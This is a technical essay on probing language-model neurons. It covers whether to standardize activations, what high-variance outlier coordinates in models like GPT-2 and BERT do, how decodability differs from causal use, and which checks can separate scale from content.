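Several recent papers standardize activations before they train a probe. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, calls this step essential because large activations would otherwise dominate the optimizer's steps, and accuracy would reflect scale more than what the probe can decode. *Ulterior Motives* also standardizes to keep differences in scale from affecting the result, in its case the 768 residual coordinates of a GPT-2 model, and then applies scikit-learn's default L2 penalty. A 2021 survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, had already passed on the same advice for neuron probing.

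Papers that select individual neurons standardize less consistently, although scale matters more for them. Neither study of hallucination neurons mentions standardization. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) standardized each dimension with training-split statistics for their L2 probes on single layers. To find a small set of neurons for grammaticality, they joined the residual activations of all layers and raised an L1 penalty until as few as 0.01% of the neurons (about ten) remained. Their description of this step does not mention standardization.

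If the probe used raw activations, the penalty would have favoured layers with large values. Activation scale can differ considerably between layers. In GPT-2, the middle layers had such high variance that Sajjad and colleagues had to cut off the axis of their plot. Scale cannot explain the whole result, because probes retrained on the selected neurons did better than probes trained on random ones, most clearly for the smallest sets. But the random sets also performed well above chance, so many neurons carry some of the signal. A different scaling could therefore plausibly have led the probe to select ten other neurons that predict grammaticality about as well.

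## When a high-variance neuron carries the concept

A neuron's scale comes from training, and a model may have learned large values for a neuron because later layers use them. Layers that read the residual stream take weighted sums of its coordinates, so for equal weights a coordinate with a larger spread has more influence. Standardization treats scale as an arbitrary choice of units. If later layers do use the large values, dividing by the standard deviation discards information about how much the neuron affects them.

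Suppose a later layer reads neurons A and B from the example with a weight of 1 each. The concept shifts that layer's input by 6 through A and by 1 through B. B predicts the concept better, and a probe on standardized activations ranks it first, but A produces most of the concept's average effect on the layer. A also adds noise with a standard deviation of 20, so its signal would be weak unless other neurons cancelled that noise.

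Some evidence suggests that outlier coordinates have a function. Kovaleva and colleagues set the normalization weights and biases of BERT-base's two outliers to zero in every layer. The model's loss when predicting hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random coordinates left it almost unchanged. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports that coordinate 1512 of LLaMA-2-7B stands out in the attention output weights of all 32 layers. Based on the weights alone, without any intervention, it suggests that such coordinates pass information between layers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of up to 290 million parameters with a separate channel for the answer. Extreme values on the first token reappeared in fixed coordinates of that channel. The paper interprets this as support for a functional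 role but does not establish what the function is.

### Decodable, used, and used for the concept

A concept is decodable from a neuron if a probe can predict the label from the neuron's activation. The model uses the neuron if changing its activation changes the model's output. To show that the model uses the neuron for this concept, we must show that the change affects behaviour related to the concept more than other behaviour.

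The last condition is hard to establish for outliers because damaging them tends to impair the whole model. After fine-tuning BERT on several tasks, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled its two outliers one at a time. Disabling coordinate 308 lowered the score for sentence similarity by 23.4 points and the score for judging grammar by 2.2, while disabling coordinate 381 lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2. When they instead disabled both coordinates before fine-tuning, all the task scores came within 3 points of the intact model's. Other neurons can therefore serve the same function, so the uneven drops don't establish that 308 represents similarity and 381 represents grammar.

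A probe can also decode information the model doesn't use, or miss information it does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes read the count accurately from the final layer's object tokens, but replacing those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens changed the answer even though probes could decode little about the count from them.

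*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by their alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. The features that ranked highly only on alignment mainly changed the probe's output. A large probe weight is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a neuron, whatever the neuron's scale.

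### A single outlier as a classifier

The best-known evidence that high-variance neurons can carry a concept comes from Rudman and colleagues. They fine-tuned eight models on five two-way classification tasks, including film review sentiment (SST-2) and paraphrase detection (MRPC). In each fine-tuned model, they took the last-layer coordinate with the highest variance and classified texts with a single threshold on it. They used training data to search for the threshold in steps of 0.5 around the coordinate's mean, then did the same for every other coordinate. The table gives accuracy averaged over the tasks and four random seeds, along with the largest variance of any coordinate before and after fine-tuning.

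| Model | Full classifier | Highest-variance coordinate | Best single coordinate | Largest variance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 619 → 3,512 |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 83.7% | 3.74 → 9.30 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% | 32.7 → 9.85 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 81.9% | 12.2 → 6.48 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 67.6% | 13.5 → 61.5 |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 0.10 → 4.87 |
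| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 87.7% | 0.02 → 13.5 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 76.6% | 0.04 → 4.68 |

In GPT-2, one coordinate nearly matched the full classifier, reaching 91.7% accuracy on SST-2 compared with 91.8%. In BERT and RoBERTa, the highest-variance coordinate did much worse, but another coordinate came within two points of the full classifier on average. The best coordinates usually had high variance too, on average at the 97th percentile in BERT and the 99th in GPT-2.

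The averages somewhat overstate how well the single coordinate does, because they include the accuracy a classifier gets by always guessing the more common label. On MRPC, that guess is right 68.4% of the time. GPT-2's full classifier reached 78.9% and its highest-variance coordinate reached 74.1%, so the single coordinate kept only about half of the improvement over guessing.

Rudman and colleagues also found that coordinates with higher variance usually classified better. This is partly by definition, since moving two class means apart increases a coordinate's total variance. If values are normally distributed within each class, an accuracy of 91.7% corresponds to an effect size of about 2.8, and the gap between the classes accounts for about two thirds of the coordinate's variance. In BERT, fine-tuning raised the largest variance almost fiftyfold, so much of the relation may come from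 fine-tuning pushing the classes apart along some coordinates. However, fine-tuning lowered the largest variance in the two larger Pythia models, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

The threshold search may add a further bias. On a grid with steps of 0.5, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 has only one useful threshold, its mean. That threshold works well when the classes are equally common but less well on an imbalanced task like MRPC, so low-variance coordinates are at a disadvantage there.

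A probe on standardized activations would still rank a coordinate like GPT-2's near the top, because that coordinate's effect size on SST-2 is larger than neuron B's. Standardization mainly lowers the rank of neurons with large mean gaps and small effect sizes, such as A. The objection would hold only if the model made important use of a neuron from which the concept is hard to decode.

This 2023 result comes from models of at most 410 million parameters that were fine-tuned on the labels being predicted. Probing studies usually keep the model frozen, and Rudman and colleagues did not run the threshold test on the models before fine-tuning. They conclude that the outlier drives the model's decisions, but they never changed its value, so their results show that the labels can be decoded from the outlier, not that the model uses it. Later research has mostly examined what outliers do in frozen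 models.

### Removing the mean or the variation

Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, tested whether GPT-2's ordinary text prediction depends on its high-variance directions. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions account for 90% of the variance. Removing all variation along them while keeping the mean did not make the predictions worse.

This result seems to conflict with the damage Kovaleva and colleagues found. Quemy's explanation is that setting a coordinate to zero removes its mean as well as its variation. A coordinate that is always near 180 works like a constant that later layers depend on, so removing it disrupts the model even if its variation around the mean is irrelevant. A linear probe with an intercept is unaffected by the mean, so damage from zeroing a neuron is not evidence that the probe was right to select it for its variation. The two studies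 also used different models and layers, and Kovaleva and colleagues saw little effect when they disabled BERT's outliers in the last layer alone.

Quemy also shifted the final-layer activations by 5% of a typical activation vector's length along different directions. Shifts along the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive changed GPT-2's predictions by an average of 6.0 nats (a unit used here for the difference between probability distributions). The average was 0.56 nats for eight random directions and 0.12 for the eight with the highest variance.

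However, pushing the same distance along every direction puts the high-variance directions at a disadvantage. Quemy's figures imply that the top direction alone holds about 84% of the variance. One standard deviation along it is then about 80 times as long as one along a typical direction outside the top two, so the same push is a much smaller change relative to normal variation. The removal experiment is better evidence because it removes all the variation that occurs on real text.

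The result does not hold for every model. In the final layers of Pythia-70M and the three Qwen models tested, the highest-variance directions were about as useful for prediction as the directions that most affect the output, so variance is at least a rough guide to function there. When Quemy kept only 32 directions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 183 with the highest-variance directions and 189 with those that most affect the output. Both are much worse than the intact model's 13.2.

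### Outliers that favour frequent words

Macocco and colleagues identified a specific function for last-layer outliers, which they define by a large median magnitude. In pythia-12b, setting 36 outlier coordinates to zero lowered the accuracy of next-word prediction from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random coordinates changed it by at most 0.1 points. Without the outliers, the model also predicted 11,116 distinct tokens instead of 7,504. When they zeroed everything except the outliers, it predicted just 195 distinct tokens, most often "the".

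The outliers push the model towards common words almost regardless of context. When pythia-12b predicted "States", they still added about 5 points to the score of "the", about as much as they add to common words that the model predicts. "States" scored higher because the other coordinates outweighed this push. Macocco and colleagues therefore compare the outliers to a constant term. They found this mechanism in five of eight models. In opt-13b and gemma-9b, the outliers contributed almost nothing to the scores of common words, and removing them lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

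These coordinates vary, unlike a true constant, and many of them correlate with the frequency of the predicted token far more strongly than ordinary coordinates do. If a concept's positive and negative examples differ in word frequency, they will therefore separate along these coordinates, even if the model doesn't represent the concept there. Medical text, for instance, probably leads a model to predict rarer words than everyday conversation does. French text could do the same in a model trained mostly on English.

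Suppose neuron A has a correlation of 0.4 with the log frequency of the predicted word, and the average log frequency differs between the classes by half a standard deviation. Since A's standard deviation is 20, its mean gap is 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 = 4, four times the gap of B or C. Ranking by mean gap would put A first for medical text, and for any other topic with a similar difference in word frequency. Standardization reduces A's gap to 0.2 standard deviations, so A would rank below B and C. But with 1,000 examples, that gap is still more than three standard errors from zero, so A could appear on a long list of relevant neurons.

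Word frequency may matter too. Macocco and colleagues cite an earlier study by Puccetti and colleagues, which found that extreme coordinates in BERT's hidden layers correlated with the frequency of the input tokens. Removing those coordinates seemed to make BERT predict more common words, the opposite of what happened in Macocco and colleagues' models. The link between outliers and frequency therefore depends on the model and the layer.

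### Neurons that detect AI-written text

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used interventions to test whether a sparse probe had selected meaningful neurons. They looked for neurons in BERT-base that distinguish human writing from text by six language models. For each of the six, they took 7,500 texts from the RAID benchmark, half of them human-written. They recorded the residual stream in all 12 layers at BERT's first token, a special marker often used to represent the whole text. This gave 9,216 neurons per text.

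Every neuron was standardized on the training data before any probe was fitted, so raw scale is unlikely to explain which neurons were selected first. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then selected neurons in 15 runs, from five folds and three random seeds. With about 6,000 training texts and C = 0.005, the first neuron to enter the probe needed a correlation of about 0.07 with the labels. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the largest chance correlation among 9,216 unrelated neurons would be about 0.05.

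Between 45 and 62 neurons per generator were stable, meaning that the probe selected them in at least 12 of the 15 runs. A new probe trained on these neurons alone was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for an L2 probe on all 9,216 neurons. The sets of selected neurons also overlapped heavily between runs, with average Jaccard similarities of 0.67 to 0.76. Differences in scale cannot explain this stability, because the neurons had equal variances.

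The lists of stable neurons overlapped little between generators. The average Jaccard similarity between two lists was 0.073, though this was about 24 times what chance would give. For the four instruction-tuned generators, 30% to 36% of the stable neurons were in BERT's last layer, compared with 13% for GPT-2 and 4% for MPT, the two generators without instruction tuning. When Blicharz and Grunwald selected neurons on four families of generators and tested on a fifth, a probe on the selected neurons still kept 86% to 94% of the full probe's accuracy.

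They also compared the L1 selection with a simpler method that keeps every neuron whose AUROC is above 0.7 or below 0.3. The Jaccard similarity between the two lists was 0.05 to 0.19, and they concluded that the methods select largely different neurons. But a short list and a much longer one have a low Jaccard similarity even if the longer list contains every neuron in the shorter one. The last column gives an estimate of the number of shared neurons, based on the average list sizes and similarities.

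| Generator | L1 list | AUROC list | Jaccard | Shared neurons (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 491 | 0.127 | 64 |
| LLaMA | 64 | 308 | 0.139 | 45 |
| MPT | 61 | 784 | 0.054 | 43 |
| Mistral | 58 | 238 | 0.148 | 38 |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 86 | 0.096 | 15 |
| Cohere | 72 | 38 | 0.185 | 17 |

For the first four generators, about two thirds or more of the L1 neurons were also on the AUROC list, so most of them were good predictors by themselves. The L1 penalty mainly left out neurons with overlapping information. For GPT-2, the two lists were similar in length but differed in which neurons they included.

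### What the patching experiment tested

To test whether the selected neurons matter, Blicharz and Grunwald used activation patching, which copies activations from one input into another. They replaced the selected neurons' values on a human-written text with their values on an AI-written text of the same genre, then checked whether the L2 probe's prediction flipped to AI. They also tried mean ablation, which replaces each selected neuron's value with its average.

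| Generator | Flips, selected neurons | Flips, random neurons | Accuracy lost under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.03 points |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 0.11 points |
| MPT | 1.52% | 0.14% | 0.05 points |
| Mistral | 1.73% | 0.12% | 0.10 points |
| LLaMA | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.11 points |
| Cohere | 8.15% | 0.79% | 1.06 points |

Copying the selected neurons' values from AI-written texts into human-written ones flipped predictions 10 to 16 times as often as patching the same number of random neurons. Copying human values into AI-written texts flipped them 7 to 12 times as often. Mean ablation had almost no effect except for Cohere. These results are compatible because patching moves a neuron's average from one class to the other, while ablation moves it only to the midpoint. In both tests, more than 9,000 unedited neurons still supported the original prediction.

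Blicharz and Grunwald argue that patching would not have flipped so many predictions if the L1 probe had selected only "high-variance correlates". Standardization had already given all the neurons the same variance, so they don't need this argument to rule out scale in their own selection. The argument would also fail for a probe trained on raw activations. In the four-neuron example, the L2 probe at λ = 10 depends mostly on A. Copying A's value from a random text with the concept into one without it flips about 28% of predictions. Copying B's value flips only about 12%, although B is by far the better predictor. Patching D flips almost none, so comparing A with an unimportant neuron like D would make A look highly causal.

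The output they measured also came from the probe, not from BERT. They edited stored activations and passed them to the probe without running BERT again, so a change to a layer-1 neuron did not change the values from layers 2 to 12, although it would have in BERT. If a neuron's activation differs between the classes and the neuron has a large weight in the probe, patching it will change the probe's prediction whether or not BERT uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, features with both properties changed the probe's output but had little effect on the model's answers. The patching results are good evidence that the L2 probe relies more on the selected neurons than on random ones, but they give no evidence about what BERT does with the selected neurons.

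Coordinate 308 in layer 12 was among the ten neurons with the largest L1 weights for both GPT-4 and LLaMA. It is one of the two BERT-base outliers that Kovaleva and colleagues identified, though Blicharz and Grunwald do not mention the connection. It was still selected after standardization, so its selection must come from its relation to the labels, alone or together with other neurons.

That relation may have little to do with AI authorship as such. In both cases, 308 was the neuron most strongly correlated with mean word length, at 0.41 and 0.44. Longer words tend to be rarer, so 308 may respond to word frequency, as the outliers in other models do. Its correlation with word length was positive both times it appeared, while that of neuron 531 in layer 5 was negative both times. Blicharz and Grunwald stress that the correlation is positive for some generators and negative for others, but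 they compare different neurons.

### Separating scale from content

The simplest check for an effect of scale is to rescale one neuron and refit the probe with the same penalty. If the neuron's contribution changes a lot, it depended on scale. In the joint probe at λ = 10, dividing neuron A's activations by 20 reduces its share of the four neurons' summed contributions from 63% to 14%. If the share stays the same, scale doesn't explain why the probe selected the neuron, but a confound such as word frequency still might.

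Comparing the selected neurons with random ones is more informative if both groups have about the same variance. Most neurons in a layer have ordinary variances, so a high-variance neuron can outperform randomly chosen ones for reasons unrelated to the concept. The most extreme neurons may be impossible to match because there are so few of them. Rudman and colleagues found only two outliers in BERT before fine-tuning and six in GPT-2.

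Shuffling the labels avoids this problem because it compares each neuron with itself. With 400 texts from the example and shuffled labels, A has the largest mean gap about 96% of the time, almost as often as with the real labels (99%). On standardized activations, each of the four neurons would have the largest gap in about a quarter of the shuffles.

Clipping can show whether a few extreme values are responsible for a neuron's high variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) clips the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations from their means before computing its statistics. In the models it covers, the largest coordinate accounted for about 9% of the total variance on average and at most 17%, so neuron A's 99% is an extreme case. Clipping would hardly change A, because A varies widely on all inputs rather than spiking on a few. A normally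 distributed neuron is more than three standard deviations from its mean on only 0.3% of inputs.

A researcher can control for word frequency by choosing examples so that both classes have the same distribution of frequencies. Matching should cover both the words in the text and the words the model predicts next, since outliers have been linked to both. In the medical example, A's gap of 4 would vanish after matching. Frequency alone cannot explain any gap that remains after matching. But matching can remove real signal when rare words are part of the concept, as they are in medical text, so a smaller gap is ambiguous.

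These checks test whether the concept can be decoded. Testing whether the model uses a neuron requires changing it while the model runs, and the size of the change matters. Adding 6 to A moves it by 0.3 standard deviations, while adding 6 to B moves it by 12, far outside its normal range. Moving every neuron by the same number of standard deviations keeps each edit within the range the model normally encounters. It also avoids a problem in the interventions of Antverg and Belinkov and in the hallucination studies, where neurons with large mean gaps or output shares could get larger edits. Edits of equal length instead measure how sensitive the model is to each unit of change, so reporting both is useful.

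A neuron's influence also depends on the normalization weight that scales it before the next layer. This weight can shrink a large coordinate almost to zero, as in the model that Qiu and colleagues trained, or amplify it, as Macocco and colleagues conclude happens in the final normalization layer of pythia-12b. They found that 16 of that layer's 52 unusually extreme weights belonged to the 36 outliers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The matrices after the normalization layer can change the neuron's influence again. Multiplying the neuron's standard deviation by the gradient of the model's output with respect to its activation gives a more complete estimate, because the gradient accounts for every later layer. This estimate is accurate only for small changes, so it is still worth actually editing the neuron.

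To show that the model uses a neuron for the concept, a researcher has to compare how editing the neuron affects behaviour related and unrelated to the concept. One could edit several neurons, match the edits' side effects on neutral text as Sadeghi and Becker did for steering directions, and then compare how the edits affect behaviour tied to the concept. For coordinate 308, this test would need a BERT model fine-tuned to detect AI-written text, because frozen BERT has no output for that judgement.
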